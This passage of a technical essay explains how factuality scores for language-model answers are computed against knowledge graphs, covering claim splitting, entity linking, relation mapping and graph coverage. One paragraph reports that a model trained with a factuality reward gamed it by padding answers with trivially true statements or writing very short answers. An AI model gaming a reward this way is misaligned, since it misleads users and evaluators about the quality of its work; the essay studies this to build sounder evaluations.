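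The likely reason is that every extra part gives the checker another chance to reject something true. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts, independently of each other, it will reject 19% of supported four-part claims. The attributable rate avoids this problem because it doesn't require every part of an answer to pass. But these results are still a reason not to split a claim further just because it is possible.

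Splitting did help when scoring whole biographies. Across five checking models, TriQua's scores differed from human FActScore ratings by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 to 10.1 points when it scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the human ratings were calculated as the fraction of atomic facts that were supported. A method that counts similarly small units has an advantage in matching those ratings, whether or not such units are best.

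### Why over-splitting isn't harmless

To check the first stage of MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of claims that their trained splitters had extracted from medical answers. They found that 12 sets were over-split, eight were under-split and three contained invented claims.

They describe over-splitting as benign because the extra claims can still be verified, so the scores for whole answers don't change. In their example, a splitter turned one fact about the diabetes drug metformin into two claims: that it works by reducing glucose, and that it reduces glucose production in the liver.

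Their own formula shows that this can change the score. They define an answer's faithfulness as the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. Suppose an answer has three claims and only the one about metformin has support:

| Claims scored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Original three claims | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Supported claim counted twice | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| One unsupported claim counted twice | 1/4 = 0.25 |

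A duplicate claim changes the score unless all of the claims have support or none do. These changes can cancel out across many answers, but only if duplicates are equally common among supported and unsupported claims. That seems unlikely to hold exactly, because familiar facts may be easier both to rephrase and to find in a graph. In an answer with 30 claims, ten of them supported, duplicating a supported one would raise the score only from 0.33 to 0.35. But most of the splitters that Ji and colleagues used produced three to five claims per answer, so a single duplicate could change the score a lot.

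Under-splitting tends to lower the score. One splitter merged three facts about ibuprofen into a single claim: it is an anti-inflammatory drug, it can cause bleeding in the gut, and patients with kidney failure should not take it. If a graph supports only two of those facts, the merged claim scores 0/1, while three separate claims would score 2/3.

Ji and colleagues consider claims invented during splitting the most harmful kind of error, but add that their checker catches them by marking them neutral. An attributable rate, though, counts neutral claims as unsupported, so the model's score would drop because of a claim it never wrote, even though the checker labeled that claim correctly.

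### Averages and padding

Splitting errors in short answers also affect the score more when the evaluator averages over answers than when it pools all the claims. Suppose a long answer has 20 claims, eight of them attributable, and a short one has two claims, one of them attributable. Pooling the claims gives 9/22, or 0.41, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 0.45. If the splitter duplicates the attributable claim in the short answer, the pooled rate rises to 0.43 and the average over answers rises to 0.53. If it duplicates an attributable claim in the long answer instead, the pooled rate is again 0.43, but the average over answers rises only to 0.46.

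A model can get the same benefit by writing more easy claims. Adding m attributable claims changes the rate from S/N to (S + m)/(N + m), which approaches 1 as m grows. If the answer about Lena Hart also mentioned that Bergen is a city in Norway and that Norway is in Europe, and the graph contained both facts, A would rise from 2/5 (0.40) to 4/7 (0.57) without the reader learning anything more about her.

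Models learn to pad their answers when training rewards it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used VeriScore as the reward in training Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the overall quality of answers, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers found that a model could exploit the reward by adding true but irrelevant information, or by replacing details with trivially true general statements. They checked claims against web pages, but a reward based on a knowledge graph would create the same incentive.

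To fix this, they scored the whole answer at once. An answer received 1 if the checker found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so extra true statements earned nothing. This reduced the share of incorrect claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model wrote fewer false ones. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

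All-or-nothing scoring works less well for measuring a model against an incomplete graph. The Lena Hart answer would get 1, but so would the version with a false birth year and an invented prize, because the graph contradicts neither. Requiring full support would give both versions 0. Chen and colleagues also found that the model could exploit their reward by writing very short answers, unless training penalised it enough for moving away from its original behaviour.

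Another remedy targets short answers directly. F1@K, which the fact-checking system SAFE introduced in 2024, sets a target of K supported claims and combines two quantities: precision, which is the share of claims with support, and recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

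With K = 10, F1@K gives 0.33 to an answer with two claims, both supported, and 0.80 to one with eight supported claims out of ten. But it does not prevent padding. Adding six easy, supported claims to an answer with four supported claims out of ten raises its score from 0.40 to 0.77. The choice of K is also subjective, which is why TriQua reports only precision.

Removing duplicates is simpler and less open to dispute. TriQua may split a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians into two claims that both mention the club, but it then counts the club only once. Removing duplicates reduced the average error by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in the comparison with human ratings. It would not remove the sentence about Norway, which is new information but not useful.

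### Checks for segmentation problems

The easiest check is to compare claims per answer and answer length across models. A very low number of claims can be a sign of a broken splitter. Ji and colleagues excluded one model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, from their main comparison partly because it produced only 1.19 claims per answer. A large difference between models can also mean that their scores cover very different amounts of information. With FActScore's own prompt, GPT-4 scored 55.9% and Alpaca 65B scored 46.9%. But GPT-4's biographies contained about 58 claims each and Alpaca's about 17, so GPT-4 gave roughly four times as many supported facts.

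An evaluator should also compare the claims with the original answer. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which raised the average FActScore from 35.3% to 38.0% with the standard prompt. This check is worth running separately for each model, because the same splitter can produce more unsupported claims for one model than for another. With that prompt, about 1% of the claims extracted from Alpaca 65B's biographies lacked support in the original sentence, compared with 9% for Vicuna 13B. Reading a sample of answers beside their claims will also show what the splitter left out, which can't be found by checking the extracted claims alone.

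The evaluator can check how much duplicates affect the score by grouping claims that imply each other and counting each group once. Grouping needs some care because a general claim (Hart worked at the laboratory) and a more specific one (she led it) may have different verdicts.

Finally, the evaluator can rerun the test with a different splitter that divides text more coarsely or more finely, keeping the answers, graph and checker the same. The difference between the two scores roughly shows how much the result depends on segmentation. If two models swap ranks, as Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B did, the evaluator has no good reason to call either more accurate.

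## Matching claims to entities and relations in the graph

After splitting an answer into claims, the evaluator checks whether the graph contains a triple that states the same thing as each claim. The search can miss a triple that supports a true claim, which lowers the match rate (s). It can also accept a triple as proof of a false claim, which raises the false-match rate (f).

Looking up claims under the wrong item can account for much of an unsupported rate. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) describes a program that checked 76 claims against Wikidata. GPT-4.1 had generated the claims about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The program verified 36 of them (47.4%), failed to find 13, could not handle the relation in one and rejected the other 26. The researchers inspected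 those 26 by hand and found that 24 were correct, but the program had looked them up under the wrong item. For example, it matched "Hamlet" to the 1948 film, so it rejected the claim that Shakespeare wrote Hamlet.

If Wikidata contains all 24 true claims that the program failed to match, the program matched 36 of the 60 true claims that Wikidata covers, a match rate of 0.60. Garrido-Merchán and Puente report a corrected accuracy of 96.8% (60 of 62), which excludes the 14 claims the program could not check. Counting every unmatched claim as a hallucination would have given a rate of 52.6% (40 of 76).

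### Linking names to the right entities

The program first has to find the names in the answer. Replacing pronouns with those names can introduce errors. Suppose an answer reads, "Lena Hart took over the laboratory from Ada Lund. She was born in Oslo." If "she" means Lund but the program substitutes Hart, a true claim about Lund becomes a false one about Hart.

Entity linking then usually takes two stages. A search retrieves candidates whose names resemble the one in the text, and a program or language model uses the context to pick one. Li, Galimov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking*, give the example of a stock market report that mentions a fall in "Target" alongside price changes for Saks and Home Depot. The candidates include an American retailer, an Australian department store chain, a television series and a film. The other shops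 and the share prices point to the American retailer, but a claim that reads only "Target fell 3 percent" lacks those clues. The linker should therefore take the whole answer as input, not just the isolated claim.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing the entity for every name, Li and colleagues measured accuracies from 71% on a set of web pages to 90% on a set of news articles. A newer test by Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, shows how much depends on the kind of name. They gave GPT-5.4-mini up to 16 candidates for each name, which came from Wikipedia's own search, from keyword search over a curated list, or from a trained retriever. These are its F1 scores:

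| Names | Wikipedia search | Keyword search | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive names | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Shared names, famous meaning intended | 79.6 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| Shared names, less famous meaning intended | 59.7 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Average over all nine datasets | 82.2 | 86.3 | 88.5 |

Even when the right candidate was on the list, the model could choose a more famous one. In several football reports, it linked "England" to the country instead of the national team. Simpler linkers rely on fame by design. *CADEL* (2026) reports that, in Japanese administrative documents, choosing the most popular Wikidata item with a matching name put the right one first about 69% to 76% of the time.

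Linking a claim to the wrong entity usually makes it look unsupported, because the wrong entity seldom has the right facts. This can happen even when the two entities are closely related. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of names in historical texts, examined 100 linking errors and found that in 41 of them the program chose the same entity or a related one. Wikidata has separate items for the god Apollo and for Phoebus, for instance, so a fact entered under one may be missing from the other. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) found that language models also tend to choose an entity that is broader or narrower than the right one. Polat and colleagues saw this with "Asian Cup", where the model chose the tournament in general instead of the 1996 edition.

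A wrong link can also make a false claim appear supported. If a model falsely writes that the chemist Lena Hart was born in Oslo, and the linker matches her to another Lena Hart who was born there, the claim counts as attributable. Merging entities that share a name can have the same effect. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a collection of encyclopedia articles written by language models, lists among its limitations that it may merge different places named Dresden.

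Invented entities are a particular risk because the graph has no entry for them. The linker should leave them unlinked, but language models don't do this reliably. Polat and colleagues allowed the model to answer "None of the candidates". When keyword search had failed to retrieve the right entity, GPT-5.4-mini gave that answer only 45% of the time on average, and otherwise picked a wrong entity. With Wikipedia's search the figure was 29%. These cases all involved real entities, so they don't directly measure what happens with invented ones. Still, a linker that behaves this way could easily match an invented "Marie Curel, born in Warsaw" to Marie Curie, and the claim about her birthplace would then count as supported.

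### Everyday words and specialist terms

Names of symptoms are harder to link than names of people, because people describe symptoms in many ordinary ways. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification* (*iScience*, 2025), Hamed, Crimi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for thousands of pairs linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene. They looked up each term in a specialist ontology, a structured vocabulary with approved names and synonyms.

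| Term | Found by exact name | Found by name or synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, in drug pairs | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| Disease, in symptom pairs | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Drug | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Symptom | 49.3% | 61.1% |

Diseases in the gene pairs matched by exact name 88.1% of the time, so the range for diseases was 88% to 97%, compared with 49% to 61% for symptoms. Even if a graph contained every correct disease–symptom fact and the program made no other mistakes, only about 60% of these claims would match (0.989 × 0.611).

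Hamed and colleagues found that ChatGPT used everyday wording ("itchy blisters" for "blister"), added detail ("rapid weight loss" for "weight loss") and combined symptoms, as in a bull's-eye rash. A program could match many of these to terms in the graph by dropping adjectives or accepting similar terms, but that is risky. The researchers also match "seizures" with "febrile convulsion" and "sad mood" with "depression", but many seizures have nothing to do with fever, and a sad mood is not necessarily depression. Treating the terms as equivalent would let a fact about one support a false claim about the other.

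Their check of the pairs was even looser. They counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared in the same abstract in PubMed, a database of medical literature. They did not examine how the abstract related the terms, so one reporting that a drug failed to treat a disease would count as support. By this test, 90% of disease–drug pairs were verified in abstracts from 2020 to 2024. Their published sample of generated pairs links breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol to carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine, which are drugs for epilepsy, HIV and depression. All six names are real, so checking terms one at a time would not catch these mismatches, and the pair check would miss any whose two terms appeared in the same abstract.

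### Mapping phrases to relations

An answer might state that Hart "worked at", "joined" or "was on the staff of" the laboratory, while the graph has a single relation called "employer". *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024) matches a relation to the Wikidata relation whose description has the closest embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. *Wikontic* (2025) retrieves several similar relations that suit the types of the two entities and has a language model choose among them.

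Taking the closest relation is risky because there is always a closest one, even if none means the same thing. If a program maps "led" to "employer", it will accept (Lena Hart, employer, Nordvik laboratory) as proof that she led the laboratory. She did lead it, but the same mapping would support a claim that the laboratory's newest technician led it. Dropping a claim when no relation fits would remove it from the denominator and change the score. *LEC-KG* (2026), a system for building graphs, discards a triple if a language model can't map its relation to the permitted list, but there the effect is to keep bad triples out of a new graph.

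The direction of a relation matters too. Wikidata stores a film's cast with the film as the subject, as in (Batman & Robin, cast member, Robert Swenson), so a program that searched only for triples with the actor as the subject would miss it. A program that ignored direction would count some false claims as supported, since a triple stating that Ann is Ben's parent would also match the claim that Ben is Ann's parent. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) lists swapped subjects and objects as a common extraction error, and proposes to have the model describe each triple in a sentence and then check whether the two agree.

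Recent measurements show that language models often disagree with human annotators about relations:

- GPT-5 mini's F1 score on academic abstracts ranged from 6% for "sequence-of" to 40% for "superclass-of" in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026).
- Seven open models scored between 7% and 53% when given a list of permitted relations and a basic prompt, according to *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026).
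- Tools using Gemini 2.5 scored between 17% and 57% on three abstracts tested by Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts*. For one abstract, the four tools they compared all found only one of the 15 reference triples.

But *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that only 2.4% of 6,014 triples extracted by a language model were anomalous. The difference is probably because that study checked whether each triple was faithful to its source, regardless of wording, while the others checked whether a model had found the same triples as a human annotator, usually using a fixed list of relations. Models seem to be good at restating a text as triples and much worse at reproducing someone else's choice of triples. Checking claims against a graph requires some of that ability to match another person's choices, but it is easier because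 the evaluator already has a claim to look for.

Accuracy also varies by relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) used the small model Qwen3-4B to classify sentences by Wikidata relation. The F1 score was 98.8% for "constellation" but 66.5% for "follows", which can link two books, films or events in a series. A single match rate for a whole graph would hide that difference.

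Lenient matching can make such scores look better. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, raised a system's F1 score from 0.26 to 0.70, partly with a better prompt and partly by treating 25 groups of relations as synonyms. One group contains spouse, mother and father, so an evaluator who used those groups to check claims would count a triple recording Ann as Ben's wife as support for the claim that she is his mother.

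Even when a claim is mapped correctly, the check can give the wrong result if the graph uses a relation inconsistently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that Wikidata's "creator" relation for a sculpture often gives the foundry that cast it, such as Susse Frères for Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*. That triple would support a model's false claim that Susse Frères was the sculptor, but not the correct claim that Giacometti was.

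### Dates, quantities, negation and conditions

A claim can match a triple's entities and relation but differ in a detail, sometimes only in format. *FactNet* (2026) converts dates and units to a standard form before comparing them, so that "14 March 1879" matches "1879-03-14". The program also has to accept a triple with the full date as support for "born in 1879", but not accept a triple with only the year as support for the full date.

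Quantities often need a time and place, as the French population figure did. *LEC-KG* turns "Forest coverage reached 23.04%" into (Forest coverage, hasValue, 23.04%), which omits the country and year, so a false claim about one country could match another country's figure. Facts can also go out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, although Roku moved to San Jose in 2019.

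Negation can reverse a verdict. One claim in the ClaimVer examples is that Southwest Airlines has never operated any Boeing 737 models, and the search found the triple (Boeing 737 MAX, operator, Southwest Airlines). ClaimVer correctly labelled the claim contradicted. But the claim's match score, which measures its resemblance to the triple, was 0.933, higher than the scores of five of the six attributable claims in the same examples. A program that relied on resemblance alone would have accepted the claim.

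When a claim includes a condition that the graph doesn't record, the matching program has to risk one of the two kinds of error. For example, a graph may state that a drug treats a disease but not which patients can take it. A strict program would mark "the drug treats the disease in adults" as unsupported, even if it is true. A lenient program would accept that claim, but it would also accept "the drug treats the disease in newborns", which may be false and dangerous.

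### How the losses multiply

A claim gets its match only if every step works. Suppose a program links the subject correctly 92% of the time and the object 92% of the time, maps 85% of relations correctly and handles 95% of dates, conditions and other qualifiers correctly. If the errors are independent, the match rate is the product:

s = 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

About 32 of every 100 true claims would therefore be counted as unsupported even though the graph contains the facts. No single step looks especially bad, and raising the relation step to 95% would only bring the match rate to 0.76.

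Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because an obscure subject may have both an ambiguous name and unusual relations. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the match rate is 0.85, the accuracy of the worst step. If no claim has more than one error, the match rate is 1 − (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.05), or 0.64. The step accuracies give only this range, so the evaluator has to test the whole pipeline to find the actual match rate.

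Errors can also be correlated across the claims in an answer. If a biography makes 20 claims about Lena Hart and the program links her name to the wrong person, it will probably count all 20 as unsupported. Even if 92% of subject links are right overall, some biographies will score close to zero for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. A test with 1,000 claims from 50 biographies therefore gives much less information about subject linking than one with 1,000 unrelated claims.

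The false-match rate f can't be calculated from this product. Most mistakes leave a false claim unsupported, which is the correct result. A false claim is marked as supported only if a mistake happens to lead to a suitable triple or the program accepts weak evidence. The design of the final comparison therefore affects f more than s.

### ClaimVer's path search

ClaimVer looks for paths between the Wikidata entities named in the text, and a language model then labels the claims. It searches outwards from several entities at once, through their neighbours, until two searches meet. It returns at most four paths of up to three links each, because Dammu and colleagues found that looser limits brought in triples that were less relevant.

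Paths let the program combine facts. The triples (Lena Hart, place of birth, Bergen) and (Bergen, country, Norway) together support the claim that Hart was born in Norway, though neither does alone. But a path can also connect two entities without proving a claim about them. If Hart's employer, the Nordvik laboratory, were in Denmark, a path would connect her to Denmark without showing that she was Danish.

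The search can miss support that is in the graph. A missed or wrong link leaves it without the right starting point, and the limit of four paths may exclude the relevant one when two entities have many connections. Wikidata also stores dates and numbers as values, not entities, so a search for paths between entities may never retrieve Hart's year of birth.

The labelling step can invent support. ClaimVer's definition of attributable requires triples to support a claim fully, but three of the six attributable claims in the published examples don't meet it:

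| Claim | Evidence accepted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Swenson played Bane as a tertiary villain in *Batman & Robin* | He was a cast member | Which role he played |
| Crater Lake is the main feature of its national park | The lake is in the park | That it is the main feature |
| Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse | Two other Airbus companies have links to France or Toulouse, and Blagnac is in France | Where Airbus itself is based, and that Blagnac is a suburb |

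In the first case, the model's explanation was that Swenson's involvement in the film "is a requirement" for the claim, which is true but would be equally true for any other role. In the Airbus case, its explanation was that the triples confirm Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse, but none of them does. The model may have supplied that fact from memory. These claims are probably all true, so they don't count as false matches, but the same reasoning would let false claims through. The examples are also illustrations, not a random sample, so half is not an estimate of how often this happens.

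### GraphEval's entailment test

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) avoids entity linking and relation mapping by building a graph from the answer and checking it against text. It makes one call to a language model, Claude 2 in the paper's tests, to turn the answer into triples. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment (whether one text follows from another) then compares each triple with the source text the answer should be based on. If the smaller model gives any triple a probability above 0.5 of being inconsistent with the source, GraphEval flags the whole answer.

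The researchers tested this on machine-written news summaries, using three entailment models. Extracting triples before applying the models raised balanced accuracy, the mean of accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 11 points, for one model on the longest summaries, but on summaries averaging 18 words the change was between −0.3 and +1.3 points.

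GraphEval keeps names and relations as ordinary text, so it can't pick the wrong Wikidata item or relation. Its main weakness is extraction, which Sansford and colleagues acknowledge may lose some information. Their prompt also tells the model to discard any triple that doesn't make sense as a sentence. The entailment model doesn't receive anything the extraction leaves out, such as a "not", so it can't detect errors there.

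GraphEval flags an answer if any one of its triples fails, which raises the false alarm rate, just as requiring every part of a split claim to pass does. If it wrongly failed 5% of supported triples, and those errors were independent, it would flag 40% of accurate answers that contain ten triples. An evaluator who wanted an attributable rate could instead report the share of triples that pass. To use the method with a knowledge graph, the evaluator would also have to retrieve triples from the graph, which requires the entity linking that GraphEval otherwise avoids, and turn them into sentences.

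### KEA Explain's graph comparison

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, compare the whole graph of an answer with a whole graph of reference triples. A language model turns the answer into triples, and an entity linker finds the corresponding Wikidata items. The program retrieves triples that connect those items and adds more that the language model extracts from the items' descriptions in Wikidata and Wikipedia. For each triple in the answer, it keeps the reference triple with the most similar embedding. It then groups labels with similar meanings, so that "capital of France" and "Paris" become the same label.

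Finally, a Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel measures how similar the two graphs are. It counts the node labels the graphs share, then extends each node's label with its neighbours' labels and counts again. KEA Explain repeats the extension five times and scales the result to between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the program reports a hallucination.

Suppose an answer states ten facts about Lena Hart, each linking her to a different node, and the reference graph agrees with nine. Treating links as two-way, the graphs share ten of their 11 labels in the first count. In the second they share nine, because Hart's extended label now includes the wrong fact. By the third, that difference has spread through Hart to every other node, and the graphs share no labels. The score is therefore (10 + 9) ÷ (6 × 11), or 0.29. With five wrong facts it would be 0.17, so the first mismatch lowers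 the score far more than the next four combined. A mismatch can come from a false claim, a bad link or a missing fact, which helps explain why the method can flag accurate passages.

The verdict also depends on the threshold. Haskins and Adams used 0.15 and 0.5 for two sets of news summaries and 0.3 for a set of biographies, so the answer with one wrong fact would pass at 0.15 but fail at 0.3 and 0.5. They chose each threshold to get the best result on the same benchmark, so the published scores overestimate performance on new data.

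Several steps can make an unsupported claim appear supported. Grouping similar labels may merge things that are close but different, such as two neighbouring years. The kernel's published definition counts only node labels, so "born in Bergen" and "died in Bergen" would be identical under it unless the program also stores relations as nodes. When the reference is a text and not Wikidata, the same language model builds both graphs and is prompted to represent similar triples in the same way. This reduces mismatches in wording, but the model could also represent conflicting triples as if they agreed.

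### Testing with known and corrupted claims

The match rate is the share of claims that the pipeline marks as attributable when their facts are known to be in the graph. The evaluator can measure it directly by running the pipeline on a set of such claims. The best test claims come from real model answers. A person takes a sample of true claims, searches the graph by hand and keeps those whose facts are there. Another method, which takes less manual work, is to choose triples from the graph and have a language model write them into ordinary answers. The wording should not copy the graph's own labels, because "Lena Hart's employer is the Nordvik laboratory" is much easier to match than "Hart spent her career at Nordvik". Starting from whole answers also ensures that the test includes errors made in splitting answers into claims.

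To measure the false-match rate, the evaluator makes a false copy of each claim and runs the pipeline again. Different changes test different steps:

| True claim | Corrupted copy | Step tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden is the capital of Saxony | Dresden, Ohio, is the capital of Saxony | Entity linking |
| Hart worked at the Nordvik laboratory | Hart founded the Nordvik laboratory | Relation mapping |
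| Ann is Ben's parent | Ben is Ann's parent | Direction |
| Einstein was born in 1879 | Einstein was born in 1878 | Dates |
| Hart worked as a chemist | Hart never worked as a chemist | Negation |

Each copy has to be false, not just missing from the graph. Changing "worked at" to "led" would be a mistake in Hart's case, because she did lead the laboratory. Relations with only one possible value, such as date of birth, are safest. The changes should also be plausible, since real hallucinations usually are. Replacing Bergen with something that isn't a place would make f look lower than it is.

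Suppose the pipeline accepts 272 of 400 known claims and 20 of 400 corrupted ones. Then s is 0.68 and f is 0.05, with 95% margins of error of about 4.6 and 2.1 percentage points if the claims are independent. The margins will be wider if many claims share a subject. Accuracy varies widely between relations and between famous and obscure names, so the test claims should have roughly the same mix of both as the answers being scored. The evaluator should also calculate s and f separately for each common relation.

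Another useful check is to delete the supporting triples from a copy of the graph and rerun the known claims. The claims are still true, but the graph no longer supports them, so any that are still marked attributable were judged on weak evidence or from the language model's memory. A test with only false claims could miss this problem, because the model may reject them from memory without using the graph.

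## Estimating how much the graph covers

The graph's coverage (c) is the share of a model's true claims that have matching facts in the graph. Testing a pipeline on facts already in the graph shows how often it finds them, but doesn't measure coverage. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, point out that even curated graphs such as Wikidata can be incomplete or outdated, yet methods that compare claims with a graph still depend on it being complete. An evaluator therefore has to measure coverage separately.

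### Four kinds of gap

The graph can fail to support a true claim for four reasons, which these invented claims about Lena Hart illustrate:

| Gap | True claim | What the graph contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entity | Hart studied under Ada Lund | No node for Lund |
| Missing relation | Hart kept bees as a hobby | No relation for hobbies |
| Missing fact | Hart won the Halden Medal | Both nodes and an "award received" relation, but no triple joining them |
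| Outdated fact | The Nordvik laboratory is in Oslo | Its former location, Bergen |

The first three gaps usually leave a claim undetermined. An outdated fact can make a true claim look contradicted, so it also affects a strict rate that counts only contradictions.

Adding triples can fill in missing entities and facts, but adding a missing relation requires changing the graph's design. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, found this gap while building GPTKB, a graph of facts taken entirely from a language model. They asked GPT-4o-mini for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each entity named in the answer, and so on until they had 101 million triples. The model produced a lot of information about art periods and hobbies, which they say existing graphs do not cover.

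Models also favour descriptive relations. A later version of GPTKB, made with GPT-4.1, uses the relation "notableFor" almost a million times. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that this version emphasises such relations much more than Wikidata does. Other claims do not fit neatly into a triple. The newest version, GPTKB 2.0, contains (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), where the model put the second city into the relation's name because a distance involves two places and a number.

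### Why counting entities overstates coverage

The easiest check is to see whether the graph has the entities that a model mentions. The GPTKB researchers did this for Wikidata, and they also checked samples of entities and triples against the web. The figures below come from the original paper, from *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) and from Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, which describes GPTKB 2.0:

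| Model | Entities in Wikidata | Entities verified on the web | Triples verified on the web | Triples judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 74% | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 85.3% | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.2% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 0.5% |

If every entity found in Wikidata is real, Wikidata had about half of the verified entities in the first two versions of GPTKB and about two thirds of those in version 2.0. Version 2.0 has 1.6 million entities, compared with 6.1 million in version 1.5, so the share may have risen because the newer version includes fewer obscure entities rather than because Wikidata improved.

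An entity's absence from Wikidata is poor evidence that the model invented it. In GPTKB 2.0, 90.5% of the absent entities could be verified on the web, and only 4.6% had no supporting evidence. However, the original GPTKB included fictional characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", that GPT-4o-mini apparently made up by continuing a series.

Finding an entity shows only that the graph has a node for it, not that it has the facts in the claim. Coverage is the product of two shares:

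c = e × k

Coverage is e × k, where e is the share of true claims whose entities are in the graph and k is the share of those claims whose facts are also in the graph. If e is 0.90 and k is 0.60, coverage is 0.54. An entity count estimates only e, so it overstates coverage unless k is 1.

The graph's total size is even less informative, because many of its items are scholarly articles, which add little to the coverage of a biography. Ghosh and colleagues count 45.5 million scholarly articles and 77.3 million other items in Wikidata in July 2026.

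A graph built automatically from documents can also lack most of the facts in them. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) compared five extraction setups on a benchmark with 17,284 reference facts. The best setup recovered 22.3% of the facts, and all five together recovered 35.5%. A graph built this way could have a node for most of the people in its sources and still support few claims about them.

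### How support falls as topics become more obscure

The audits of *LLMPEDIA* show the difference between covering a subject and covering the facts about it. Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They began with Vannevar Bush and followed the links in each article to new subjects, which became more obscure with each step. They sampled articles, extracted up to ten claims from each and had GPT-4.1-nano compare the claims with the subject's Wikipedia article.

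| Steps from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims verified as true | Claims judged false | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten subjects, while the others each start from a sample of 200. The share of claims verified as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, but the false share never exceeded 2.0%. Almost all of the fall was matched by a rise in claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted.

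The last three columns include only subjects that have a Wikipedia article. At step six, Wikipedia had articles on 51% of the subjects and supported 56% of the claims about them. If each subject has the same number of claims, and Wikipedia supports none of the claims about the other subjects, it supports about 29% of all claims (0.51 × 0.56), so the share of subjects covered is nearly twice the share of claims supported.

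Coverage depends on how many of the unverifiable claims are true, so that 29% is not an estimate of it. For one article, on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six unverifiable. A search of selected websites then supported five of those six. At least nine claims were true, and Wikipedia covered four of those nine, or about 44%. But web evidence did not settle every claim. Of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, 311 had usable evidence elsewhere, and 41.8% of the claims about those subjects were still unverifiable.

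Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evidence just doesn't cover the model's knowledge of them. The stable share of false claims can't establish this, because invented details about an obscure subject are also harder to refute. They repeat the conclusion in their later paper on the *LLMPEDIA* website, but they also concede that unverifiable claims may be "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell", which is the safer reading.

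These audits used Wikipedia and other web text as the reference, not a knowledge graph, so their percentages don't apply to Wikidata. Wikidata has items for many subjects without a Wikipedia article, but an item often records far less than an article would. As subjects become more obscure, a graph will probably also support fewer claims, even if the model is just as accurate.

### Looking up a sample of true claims

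The most direct way to estimate coverage is to look up claims that are known to be true. The evaluator draws claims at random from the model's answers, checks them against sources other than the graph, and then searches the graph by hand for the true ones. Suppose that 150 claims include 120 that are true, ten that are false and 20 that the evaluator can't settle. The search for the 120 true claims gives these results:

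| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fact in the graph | 66 |
| Entity missing | 12 |
| No suitable relation | 15 |
| Particular fact missing | 21 |
| Fact out of date | 6 |

Coverage is 66/120, or 0.55, even though the graph has the entities for 108 of the 120 claims (90%). An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 120) = 0.55 ± 0.09

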